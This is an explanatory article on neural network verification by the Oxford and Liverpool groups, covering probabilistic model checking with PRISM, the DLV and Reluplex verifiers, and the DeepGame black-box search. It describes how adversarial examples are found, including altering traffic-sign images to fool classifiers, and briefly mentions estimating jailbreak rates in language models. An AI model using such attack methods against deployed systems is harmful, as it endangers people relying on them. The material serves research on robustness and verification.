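# Neural network verification at Oxford and Liverpool: from probabilistic model checking to probabilistic guarantees

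## Probabilistic model checking and the two groups

Neural network verification tries to prove, by algorithm, how a trained network behaves on untested inputs. A network that reads road signs may do well on a test set and still misread a sign after a change too small for a person to notice. Testing cannot rule this out because any test set omits almost all possible images. Two British groups have worked on the problem since its early days: Marta Kwiatkowska's at the University of Oxford, and the laboratory that Xiaowei Huang set up at the University of Liverpool after leaving Oxford. Kwiatkowska was already known for PRISM, a program that computes probabilities about systems with random behaviour. Her group's first neural network tool, DLV, computed no probabilities, but much of both groups' later work involves them, in several senses that are easy to confuse. PRISM is the simplest example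 of the basic sense.

### Markov chains and queries

Model checking represents a system as a set of states and the moves between them. The checker explores every possible run and reports whether a property holds. Marta Kwiatkowska's research page gives the example of checking that a self-driving car never stalls. Probabilistic model checking attaches numbers to the moves, such as their probabilities, so that a property can concern how likely an event is or how much power a device will use in its first hour.

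The simplest model of this kind is a Markov chain, in which the probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the present state. For example, a device that keeps trying to send a message until it succeeds can be modelled as a chain with two states, "trying" and "done". If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, the device moves from "trying" to "done" with probability 0.9 and stays in "trying" with probability 0.1. Once in "done", it remains there.

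Engineers write requirements on such a chain in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time. PRISM's query language is based partly on a temporal logic called PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). The requirement that the device finish within three attempts, with probability at least 0.999, becomes P≥0.999 [F≤3 done], where F means "eventually" and ≤3 means within three steps. In the lecture slides *Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2016) use the same form for an airbag that must deploy within 20 milliseconds of its trigger.

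To check the device, write x(k) for the probability of reaching "done" within k attempts. Then x(0) = 0, and

x(k+1) = 0.9 + 0.1 · x(k),

because either the next attempt works, or it fails and k attempts remain. The values run 0.9, 0.99, 0.999. The device meets its requirement exactly, with nothing to spare, and would fail it if the query had > in place of ≥.

A yes/no answer doesn't show how close the probability is to the bound. With P=? in place of the bound, PRISM returns the probability itself, here 0.999, which is often more useful. If the true success rate per attempt is 0.89, the third value drops to about 0.9987 and the answer changes to no. Both forms of answer apply to the device only as far as the chain matches it. The chain treats the attempts as independent and leaves out the possibility of a flat battery, which would make all three fail.

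Markov decision processes model systems that also involve choices. In each state, a controller or an opponent picks an action, and the outcome is then random. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid that, when it chooses to go east, gets there with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. A strategy is a rule for making such choices. The query P≥0.8 [F≤10 goal] holds only if every strategy, even the worst, brings the robot to its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8. The query Pmax=? [¬hazard U goal] returns the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. A single PRISM query can therefore combine worst-case reasoning about choices with probabilistic reasoning about chance, so PRISM does not mark a clean break between the two ways of thinking in Kwiatkowska's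 career.

The recurrence for x(k) is a small example of value iteration, the method that probabilistic model checkers use most. With a step bound, it stops after a fixed number of rounds. Without one, it only approaches the answer, and a poorly chosen stopping rule can leave an error of unknown size. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point to later variants that guarantee the accuracy. The method is also limited by the size of the model. To study how two Bluetooth devices find each other, the PRISM team had to analyse 32 Markov chains with over 3×10¹⁰ states each, which was possible because PRISM stores models with a regular structure in compressed, symbolic form. They found that the worst-case expected discovery time was at most 5.17 seconds.

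### Games and sampling

A stochastic game extends the decision process to several players with different aims. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there, and chance then picks the next state. Queries name a coalition of players. For example, ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ P≥0.6 [¬crash U target] is true if a human operator has a strategy that gets the robot to its target without a crash, with probability at least 0.6, whatever the robot's controller does. When one side's gain is the other's loss, the game has a single value. The first side can guarantee itself at least this much, and the second can stop it from getting more. In a concurrent game, the players move at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The PRISM news page dates the first release of PRISM-games, the extension that solves such models, to February 2012. Kwiatkowska's group later recast the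 search for adversarial inputs as a game of this general type.

Exploring all the states is one way to get a probability. Statistical model checking simulates the system many times instead and counts how often the property holds. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, credit work on biological processes with spurring its development, and note that it suits models without choices and properties over a limited time. Its guarantee comes from a general fact about averages. If n independent runs satisfy the property in a proportion p̂ of cases, and the true probability is p, then Hoeffding's inequality gives

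Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

For the right-hand side to be at most δ, n must be at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). An error of 0.01 at 95% confidence means ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so n must be at least ln(40) / 0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445 runs.

The great advantage of the formula is that it does not include the number of states, so a model with ten billion states needs the same number of runs as a model with two. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. For the message-sending device, 18,445 runs would give an estimate within 0.01 of the true success probability, which is too imprecise to check a threshold of 0.999. No finite number of runs could settle a case where the true probability equals the threshold.

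Rare failures take even more samples to estimate. According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huang's laboratory, estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ to within 10% takes about 10⁷ plain samples. Subset simulation, an older method from structural engineering, reduces this to roughly 10⁵. It treats the rare failure as the last of a series of nested events, each about one tenth as likely as the one around it. It estimates the probability of each event given the one around it, then multiplies these probabilities. But to use the method, somebody has to supply a measure of how close a run came to failing.

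### The vocabulary of robustness

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that is close to a correctly classified one but that the network assigns to a different class.

How "close" two images are is usually measured with a norm, which turns the list of pixel changes into a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, L2 is straight-line distance, and L0 is the number of pixels that changed (L0 is not strictly a norm, but the literature treats it as one). In a 28 by 28 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, adding 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels moves the image a distance of 0.1 in L∞, 2.8 in L2 and 784 in L0. Turning one black pixel white moves it a distance of 1 in all three. Which change is smaller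 therefore depends on the norm, and a guarantee in one norm may be weak in another.

A network is pointwise robust at an input if it assigns the same class to every input within a stated distance of it. This does not guarantee that the class is correct or that the network is robust at other inputs. The maximum safe radius of an input is the distance to its nearest adversarial example, so pointwise robustness holds at every smaller distance.

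One way to establish such a claim is to use a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input. Suppose the winning class leads every rival by at least 2 points, and no lead can shrink by more than 5 points per unit of distance. Then no adversarial example lies closer than 2/5 = 0.4. If the best constant anyone can prove is 50, the same argument guarantees only a distance of 0.04.

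A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe case safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. The Lipschitz argument is sound as long as the constant is a true bound, but it is not complete, because at distance 0.5 it gives no verdict and the image may or may not be safe. Worst-case verdicts are still standard among tool builders. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) marks test cases as SAT if some input breaks the property and UNSAT if none does.

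### Where probability enters a claim

A verification result can be exact or approximate, depending on how close the computed answer is to the true one. It can also describe either the worst case or a probability. People often confuse these two distinctions, but all four combinations occur.

| | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | The maximum safe radius itself | A lower bound on that radius from a Lipschitz constant |
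| Probabilistic | The device's 0.999, from its Markov chain | The same probability from 18,445 simulated runs |

An approximate answer can still carry a guarantee. The Lipschitz bound may be far too low, but it errs on the safe side, and the sampled figure comes with a stated error and confidence. An estimate with neither kind of guarantee is weaker. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier methods for estimating how often a language model produces rare harmful outputs give figures with no theoretical guarantee of accuracy.

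"Probabilistic" needs unpacking too, because the randomness can sit in five different places.

- The perturbation can be random. Add noise to one image many times over, and the probability that it keeps its correct class is its probabilistic robustness. The figure depends on which noise somebody chose.
- The weights can be random. A Bayesian neural network has weights that follow a probability distribution instead of fixed values, and the claim concerns a network drawn from the posterior, the distribution that remains once the data have been taken into account.
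- The sampling procedure can be random while the network and the question stay fixed. The 95% in the Hoeffding calculation is of this kind. It measures how far to trust the estimate, and 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1% is a long way from a 95% chance of safety.
- Future use is uncertain. An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system will meet in service, and a failure rate computed from it is only as good as the forecast.
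- The environment can behave randomly: a sensor drops out, or a pedestrian steps into the road.

One result can involve several of these at once. Estimating robustness to noise by sampling involves both a random perturbation and a random sampling procedure, and the two probabilities mean different things. PRISM's probabilities mostly describe the environment or random choices inside the system under study, though sampling is also an option. Probabilities over a network's weights were new by comparison. A PRISM result and a certificate for a Bayesian neural network both contain a probability, but this is therefore weak evidence that one grew out of the other.

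### From PRISM to neural networks

The theory behind PRISM dates from the 1980s, when researchers found it hard to prove randomised algorithms correct, particularly for concurrent programs. Kwiatkowska worked in Poland at the time and later at Leicester and Birmingham. Two of her doctoral students, Gethin Norman and David Parker, became PRISM's other principal authors. The team first released PRISM publicly in September 2001 and moved to Oxford in July 2007. Version 4.0 added statistical model checking in 2011.

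PRISM is still being developed, and version 4.10 came out in January 2026. For their 2025 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues drew on about 400 application papers, on subjects ranging from network protocols to pacemakers. In one case, PRISM exposed a flaw in an earlier analysis of fault-tolerant hardware. The tool won the 2024 Test-of-Time Tool Award from ETAPS, a European group of software conferences. Its rivals include Storm and the Modest toolset.

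Neural networks first appear in the record in November 2016, on a page near the end of slides for a conference in Haifa. On that page, Kwiatkowska and colleagues listed what can go wrong in a robot's perception software, complained that machine learning offers no guarantees, and reported "some progress" on verifying neural networks. By the following summer, neural network verification was the subject of Kwiatkowska's keynote at CAV, the main conference on computer-aided verification. Kwiatkowska lists this work under safety and trust for mobile robots, funded by a British programme grant on mobile autonomy, and keeps probabilistic model checking as a separate theme. This suggests that the group came to neural networks more through robots' cameras than through probability theory, although the same people often drew on the funding for both.

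Huang was one of them. He worked at Oxford from 2015 to 2017 on the robotics grant and on VERIWARE, a European Research Council (ERC) project, according to the staff list in the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska*. He came from the University of New South Wales and had already published on logics, some of them probabilistic, for multi-agent systems. At Liverpool, he founded what is now the Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Laboratory.

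Several other researchers who recur in this work are on the same Oxford list. Min Wu wrote her doctorate there on robustness with provable guarantees (2015–2020), and Wenjie Ruan was a researcher on the robotics grant from 2017 to 2019. Andrea Patane's thesis dealt with Gaussian processes, a type of probabilistic model, and Matthew Wicker's with Bayesian neural networks. Luca Laurenti, who worked with both, came to the subject after a doctorate on noise in molecular systems. Parker collaborated from Birmingham for years and is now at Oxford. At Liverpool, Xingyu Zhao worked with Huang on reliability assessment.

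A second ERC grant, FUN2MODEL, worth £2.4 million, funded Oxford's shift towards probabilistic guarantees. The project began on 1 October 2019, according to a University of Oxford project page, and Wicker, Patane and Laurenti all held posts on it.

On his University of Liverpool page, Huang attributes his group's move from exact verification to probabilistic guarantees to scale. He describes exact verification as the gold standard, but NP-hard and infeasible for production networks. (NP-hard means, roughly, that the time every known algorithm needs can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem.) His group then tried bounds on how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data, but found them still loose for large models. He now calls two statistical methods "the practical sweet spot": conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that contains the right one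 with a chosen frequency, and randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input. His account is probably tidier than the events were, since it is a retrospective on a page that also recruits students, and his group still published a method for provable network repair in 2025. Even so, it counts against the idea that habits formed on PRISM explain the change.

### The two groups in 2026

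The Oxford team has shrunk. In May 2026 the department's page for Kwiatkowska listed one current researcher, Minghao Liu, whose project concerns responsible AI in financial services, and listed most of the neural network team as past researchers. But the publication list for FUN2MODEL at CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, runs into 2026 and includes papers on games with neural perception and on methods for computing which inputs lead a network to a given output.

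A newer line of work uses exact solvers for tasks that language models do badly. In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to schedule six jobs under ordering rules and deadlines. When asked for a schedule directly, the model put two jobs in the wrong order. When it wrote the problem as code for a constraint solver, the solver found an optimal schedule. Across three families of such problems, direct answers were rarely feasible, while the solver approach reached acceptance rates above 80% in some cases. The solver's guarantee covers only the problem as the model wrote it, so if the model leaves out a rule, the answer may break that rule. The experiments therefore checked every result against a reference version of the problem, which a real user would not have.

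Liverpool is now the larger operation. Huang coordinates RobustifAI, an 18-partner, €9.3 million European project to make generative AI robust, and has funding from the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, to estimate rare failures of AI agents. SCARCE, a method from this programme, replaces the hand-designed measure of closeness to failure in subset simulation with one learned from a network's internal representations. Wang and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules, in a simulated population where a small fraction of users are hostile. Their estimates were within 2.6% of reference values on average, but the reference values had an uncertainty of about 28%, so the test cannot show that the method is that accurate.

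The paper also proves a bound on how far the running estimate can rise above the true probability of failure, assuming that the estimate at each level is not too high on average. In a safety case, the usual concern is the opposite error, an estimate that is too low.

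## DLV: searching a neighbourhood layer by layer

When the Oxford group turned to neural networks, verifiers could handle only very small networks. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella built the first verifier in 2010. It was demonstrated only on networks with a single hidden layer and fewer than a dozen hidden units, according to *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017). DLV, short for Deep Learning Verification, ran on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) described the method, which Huang and colleagues presented at CAV in Heidelberg in July 2017.

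DLV replaces the infinitely many points near an image with a finite set, checks how the network classifies each one, and then repeats the search in deeper layers. It is meant to find an adversarial example whenever the chosen region and manipulations allow one. In *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Kwiatkowska called it the first practical automated method for verifying pointwise robustness. She contrasted it with heuristic searches, which can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out. The theory supports this contrast, but under conditions that the working tool relaxes.

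### Regions, manipulations and ladders

The first layer of a feed-forward network turns an image into a list of numbers, and each later layer turns the previous list into a new one. The list at a given layer is the image's activation there, and each number in it is one dimension. DLV can search around the image itself or around its activation at any layer.

The user chooses a region around the activation, such as all points within a given distance. Huang and colleagues assume that a person would give every point in the region the same class, so any point the network classifies differently is a mistake. The network is safe for that image and region if it gives every point the same class. At the input layer, this is pointwise robustness. The assumption is harder to make sense of at hidden layers because, as the early blog post *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* pointed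 out, a human observer could hardly judge whether a list of hidden activations is close to what it should be. In the experiments, the region is a box whose size the user sets.

DLV moves through the region in steps called manipulations. In the tool, a manipulation raises or lowers some of the dimensions by a fixed amount, the span. With two dimensions there are eight manipulations, because each dimension can go down, stay or go up, and staying in both changes nothing (3 × 3 − 1 = 8). The start and end of a manipulation are opposite corners of a box.

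A ladder is a chain of manipulations that starts at the image's own activation and stops when the next step would leave the region. All the ladders together form a tree. The tree has to be complete, so that every valid manipulation has its own branch at every point, and covering, so that the boxes along the branches fill the whole region. DLV then counts class changes. Write d(t) = 1 if step t of a ladder changes the class and d(t) = 0 if it does not, and let

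V = the largest value of d(1) + d(2) + … over all ladders.

If V = 0, the network is "safe with respect to the manipulations".

This is a weaker property than safety. Huang and colleagues prove that safety implies safety with respect to any set of manipulations, because if no point in the region changes class, no point on a ladder does. The converse holds only if the manipulations are minimal. A manipulation is minimal if no finer step within it stops at a point whose class differs from the class at both ends. If the two ends of a minimal manipulation have the same class, so does every point in its box, so it is enough to check the ends. Since the boxes fill the region, the whole region is safe if the class stays the same along every ladder.

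The paper's smallest example shows how DLV can miss a class change when the manipulations are not minimal. Huang and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve in the plane. The network has two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units each, and is over 99% accurate. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), they took the square from 2.59 to 4.59 in one direction and from 0.11 to 2.11 in the other. With a span of 1, the eight manipulations lead to the square's four corners and the midpoints of its four sides, and DLV found no class change at any of them. The network is therefore safe with respect to these manipulations, but it is not safe over the whole square, because the class changes between the points that DLV checked.

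### From one layer to the next

DLV searches one layer after another until it finds a class change or reaches the output. Huang and colleagues justify searching deeper layers with the common view that later layers represent an image in a way that makes the classes easier to separate.

Consecutive layers must meet two conditions. The deeper region, when mapped back, must cover the region in the layer before. Each manipulation in the earlier layer must also correspond to a sequence of manipulations in the deeper one, so that the deeper search includes everything in the earlier one. Huang and colleagues prove that, if both conditions hold, safety with respect to manipulations in the deeper layer implies the same in the layer before it.

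In the example, DLV picked two of the 20 units in the first hidden layer and let their values vary by about 3.6 and 3.5 in either direction. The new steps map back to different points in the plane. One of those points is in the other class, so the network now fails the check, as it should.

The "safe" verdict from the input layer was therefore true of the nine points but not of the whole square. The same caution applies when a search reaches the output layer without finding a misclassification. No deeper layer can overturn that verdict, but reaching the last layer does not make the manipulations minimal, so the verdict may still hold only for the points checked.

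DLV does much of the linking between layers with Z3, an SMT solver, which looks for values that satisfy a logical formula, here one about real numbers. To set the region in the next layer, DLV uses Z3 to test whether every activation in the old region lies inside the mapped-back version of the new one, and enlarges the new region until the test succeeds. To set the new steps, DLV looks for spans such that, for every point in the old region and every manipulation there, some sequence of new steps ends where the old manipulation did.

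In practice, solving this requirement exactly gave spans so small that the search took too much computation. DLV therefore uses an approximation, which only requires the old manipulation's end point to fall inside the box between two successive new steps. Those steps may be at most ε apart, where the user sets the precision ε. The class can still change inside that box without DLV detecting it.

DLV also uses Z3 to help turn a hidden activation back into an image. It works backwards one layer at a time, using the solver for piecewise linear layers and a direct inverse formula for layers that use the smooth sigmoid function. Max-pooling layers need a special rule because they keep only the largest value in each small patch. DLV replaces that value and reuses the patch's other values. If the solver finds no image that could have produced the activation, DLV discards the point. Otherwise, it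 runs the network on the recovered image to get the class.

To count as an adversarial example of the original image, the recovered image should also lie in the region around that image. When a search starts at a hidden layer without a specified input region, DLV can only check that some image produces the activation. The main image experiments started at hidden layers, and the tool's list of settings doesn't include an input region. Some of the resulting images are therefore visibly altered. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this about their CIFAR-10 examples, and the blog post also questioned whether such images should be called "adversarial".

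### Results on images

A single hidden layer of an image classifier is far too large to search in full. The network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 21,632 dimensions in its first hidden layer. DLV searched at most 150 of them, those with values furthest from the layer's average. If each dimension can move up one span, move down one span or stay unchanged, 150 dimensions allow 3¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 4 × 10⁷¹. DLV therefore splits them into "features" of five dimensions each, assumes that the features are independent, and manipulates them one at a time. Each of the thirty features has 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which gives 7,290 in total.

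The tool can take the features in one fixed order or try many orders using Monte Carlo tree search, a sampling method that the group's next tool relied on more heavily. Huang and colleagues ran everything on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Test set | Network parameters | Layer where the search starts | Most dimensions searched | Time to find an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 600,810 | First hidden | 150 | Up to several minutes |
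| CIFAR-10 (small colour photos) | 1,250,858 | First hidden | 500 | Seconds to 20 minutes |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | Not stated | First hidden | 1,000 | Seconds to about 20 minutes |
| ImageNet (photos, VGG16 network) | 138,357,544 | Second | 20,000 | Not stated |

On MNIST, DLV found a misclassification for most images by changing at most 100 dimensions, and for some by changing at most 30. When limited to 40 dimensions, it could search every layer through to the output and report that the network was safe with respect to the manipulations. For one CIFAR-10 image, Huang and colleagues raised the limit from 25 dimensions to 145 in steps of 20. The network's classification stayed the same until the last image in the series, which it classified as a truck.

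The traffic signs are the most worrying examples. After about 20 minutes of searching, DLV altered an image of a stop sign so that the network read it as a speed limit of 30, with 79% confidence. It took only seconds to make the network read a speed limit of 80 as a 30, with 99% confidence. These errors are real even if one doubts the proofs, because anyone can run the network on the altered images and check.

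DLV's "safe" verdicts apply only to the dimensions it searched. In the ImageNet experiment, the network classified one street sign as a "bird house" after DLV changed 6,346 of the second layer's 3.2 million dimensions, or 0.2%. For another street sign, DLV found no misclassification with 20,000 dimensions, and the paper reports it as safe for that number of changes. But 20,000 is only about 0.6% of the layer, and DLV did not vary the rest.

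Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two methods for attacking networks, using 500 random MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the network's error. (This ε is not DLV's precision.) The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) uses derivatives to pick the pixels most likely to push the image towards a chosen wrong class, and its setting θ controls how much each pixel may change. Each method's averages below cover only the images on which it succeeded.

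| Method | Setting | Success rate | Average L2 distance | Average L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 75 dimensions | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV | 150 dimensions | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV | 450 dimensions | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA | θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
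| JSMA | θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

L1 distance is the sum of the changes to all the pixels, but the figures are so small that both distances seem to be averages per pixel.

At the settings where each method succeeded on more than 97% of the images, JSMA needed the smallest changes on average, followed by DLV and then FGSM. FGSM was the fastest. DLV took one to two minutes per image and JSMA about ten, but JSMA covered all ten classes in that time, so Huang and colleagues consider their speeds similar. On a single image of a 7, DLV's many-path search found a smaller change than JSMA, with an L2 distance of 0.14 against 0.17, though this search may take longer.

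These results measure DLV as an attack. For the 500 images, it followed a single path through the features instead of doing the exhaustive search that the theorems describe. In the table, DLV with 75 dimensions found no adversarial example for 47.7% of the images, while JSMA at its weaker setting failed on only 8%. JSMA therefore succeeded on at least roughly 200 images where DLV failed. This does not prove DLV wrong, since JSMA's examples may lie outside the region that DLV searched. But DLV's failure to find an example within 75 dimensions is weak evidence that an image is robust.

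### How much of the guarantee survives

Huang and colleagues call DLV sound, and complete if the manipulations are minimal. They treat it as a search, so "complete" means that it finds an adversarial example if there is one. For a tool that gives safety verdicts, missing an adversarial example is a failure of soundness, because the tool then gives a false "safe". *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the terms in this second sense and describes DLV as always complete, and sound when its search tree is minimal. The tree in that work's own reimplementation is heuristic and may not be minimal.

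Minimality is therefore the most important condition, but Huang and colleagues say that computing minimal manipulations "is not practical". They address this by using the fact that images are discrete. A pixel in an ordinary digital image takes one of 256 values, so there is a smallest possible step, with no values in between to check. Repeated refinement must eventually reach that step.

This is a good argument at the input layer, because a search in unit steps over every allowed image would miss nothing. But Huang and colleagues call such a search impractical. Letting just ten pixels vary by up to ten levels either way gives 21¹⁰ images, about 17 trillion.

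The argument gives much weaker support for the searches in the experiments. Most of these took place in hidden layers, whose values are not whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the image experiments used a span of 1.0 and a precision of 1.0. Pixels come in steps of 1/255, but this does not imply that a step of 1.0 in a hidden layer is fine enough. The argument also does not apply to the two-dimensional example, where the inputs are continuous coordinates.

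The shortcuts can also make the search miss an adversarial example that depends on a dimension outside the chosen subset, or on a combination of features that the search never tries. Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out the first of these problems a month before the conference. They credited DLV with scaling to ImageNet classifiers, but concluded that its assumptions mean it "can no longer provide an absolute guarantee", because an attacker could manipulate a unit that the tool had treated as irrelevant.

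Later surveys disagree about how to classify DLV. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) calls it sound and complete for the region and manipulations considered, and says it scales to over 100 million parameters. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) stresses that the coarseness of the discretisation limits soundness and that the number of states can explode. Calling DLV sound and complete fits the theory with minimal manipulations, but the guarantee does not extend to the scaling results, because DLV reached VGG16 by giving up the exhaustive search that the guarantee requires. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that later work could guarantee minimality by using a Lipschitz constant.

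### Reluplex and the continuous alternative

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made nearly the opposite choices in *Reluplex*, a verifier presented at the same conference. They encoded the entire network as one problem over continuous inputs. Their method works for networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, x), leaving positive values unchanged and turning negative ones into zero.

Each ReLU unit therefore has two cases, and within each case the arithmetic is linear. A network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, far too many to try one by one when n is 300. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs these inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only if five repairs haven't resolved the inconsistency. Katz and colleagues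 found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to resolve the rest.

Reluplex was tested on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and 300 ReLU units. Reluplex and several general-purpose solvers were compared on eight simple questions about two of these networks, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the hardest. Z3 solved none, which helps explain why DLV used Z3 to link neighbouring layers rather than to analyse a whole network.

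Reluplex also checked pointwise robustness at five inputs to one network. At one input, it found an adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025. At another, it proved robustness out to 0.1 in about four hours. These results cover every real-valued input in the neighbourhood, but the tool uses floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

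Katz and colleagues objected that a "safe" result from DLV holds only if the finite set of points represents the infinite region correctly, whereas their own tool, Reluplex, can rule out "irregularities hiding between the discrete points". Huang and colleagues replied that Reluplex handles only ReLU units and that encoding a full network may not scale, since their own MNIST network has 630,016 such units. They also doubted the benefit of treating the space as continuous, because earlier research had argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples.

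The point about scale was fair in 2017, when a proof for a 300-unit network could take hours. The doubt about continuous spaces is weaker. Linear behaviour may explain why adversarial examples exist, but it gives no reason to expect a coarse grid to contain one, and the first grid in DLV's own two-dimensional example did not contain one. Network size is also a poor basis for comparing the two tools, because Reluplex proved statements about small networks, while DLV's experiments on large networks mainly produced counterexamples and partial searches.

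Reluplex could also prove properties that DLV could not express, for example that the networks it checked never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Engineers can describe that situation as ranges of five physical quantities, but nobody can describe all pictures of a stop sign as ranges of pixel values, so image verification used neighbourhoods of individual pictures instead. The blog post called this "a pretty big limitation" of DLV, and Goodfellow and Papernot added that there is no way to list every input around which a classifier should be constant.

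One way around the problem is to weight inputs by how often they occur. Huang and colleagues mention this approach, which they call risk and define as the probability of misclassification when images come from a given distribution. They set it aside because they wanted to judge individual decisions, though they remark that such averages "can be considered". DLV's definition of safety contains no input distribution. Under this definition, a region is unsafe whether one point in a billion has the wrong class or half of them do. The groups' first verifier was therefore not probabilistic. It shares with PRISM the older idea behind all model checking, which is to explore a finite set of states exhaustively.

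## DeepGame: robustness as a two-player game

DLV read the network's weights and used its activations to pick the dimensions to search. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) presented a method that needs neither weights nor activations. It sends altered images to the network, uses only the confidences the network returns, and chooses which pixels to alter based on the image itself. It treats the search as a game between two players who take turns changing the image. The following year, the group built a verifier called DeepGame on the same idea.

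### Keypoints and turns

To choose pixels, Wicker and colleagues use SIFT (the scale-invariant feature transform), an older computer vision algorithm without a neural network. SIFT blurs the image by different amounts and finds spots that are lighter or darker than everything around them. Each spot, called a keypoint, has a position, a size and a response strength, which is higher if the spot persists through several levels of blur.

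The keypoints alone may not cover the whole image, so the method turns them into a saliency distribution, which gives every pixel a probability. Each keypoint contributes a bell curve centred on its position. The keypoint's size sets the curve's width, and its share of the total response strength sets the curve's weight. If an image had two keypoints with strengths 3 and 1, their curves would get weights of three quarters and one quarter. The search picks pixels near strong keypoints most often, but it can still reach the others.

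In each round, the feature player chooses a keypoint. The pixel player then chooses pixels around it and raises or lowers their values by a fixed amount, τ. The game ends when the network misclassifies the image or the image is more than a set distance from the original. The feature player's reward is 1 divided by the distance to the adversarial example, so closer examples give a higher reward.

The pixel player can help the feature player, oppose it, or act as "nature" by drawing pixels at random from the saliency distribution. Acting as nature makes this a stochastic game of the kind PRISM-games was built for. In theory, the distance is smallest when the pixel player helps, largest when it opposes, and in between when it acts as nature.

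Wicker and colleagues explore the game with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Every altered image is a position in a tree, with the original at the root. The search walks down the part of the tree that it has already built, adds new positions at the end, plays random moves from each until the game is over, and passes the reward back up to every position along the way. On the way down, it takes the move with the highest value of

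r̄ + √(2 ln n / m),

where r̄ is the move's average reward so far, m is the number of times the search has tried it, and n is the number of times it has visited the position above. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. A move with an average reward of 0.20 after 60 tries scores about 0.59. A move with an average of only 0.10 after 5 tries scores about 1.46, so the search tries that one next, because five tries are too few to dismiss it.

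The search can stop at any time and return the closest adversarial example found so far. That example is guaranteed to be the closest possible only if the search has expanded the whole tree, which is rarely possible. Some experiments therefore stopped after 10 or 20 iterations without an improvement.

### Experiments with the black-box method

In the experiments, the pixel player always cooperated, and each of its moves set one pixel directly to its lowest or highest value. Wicker and colleagues ran the method on 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the average number of changed values with published figures for two attacks that do use the network's internals.

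| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Game, one minute per image | 14.1 | 9 |
| JSMA, first variant | 17 | 25 |
| JSMA, second variant | 20 | 20 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack, which treats the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem, needed the fewest changes on MNIST. The order on CIFAR-10 is unclear because the attack's figure of 5.8 is in pixels, while the game's figure of 9 is in colour values. Each pixel has three colour values, so the attack changed between 5.8 and 17.4 of them. The game was much faster than both JSMA, which takes several minutes per image, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which takes about ten times as long as JSMA. But Wicker and colleagues took the rivals' figures from Carlini and Wagner's paper rather than rerunning the attacks, so small differences in the table mean little.

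Nexar, a dashboard camera company, had published more than 18,000 images for a competition to label each one as showing a red traffic light, a green one or none. The winning network was over 90% accurate. Each image has 37,632 colour values, and the game could change the network's answer by altering, on average, only 4.85 of them, fewer than two pixels' worth. This took 0.3 seconds per image.

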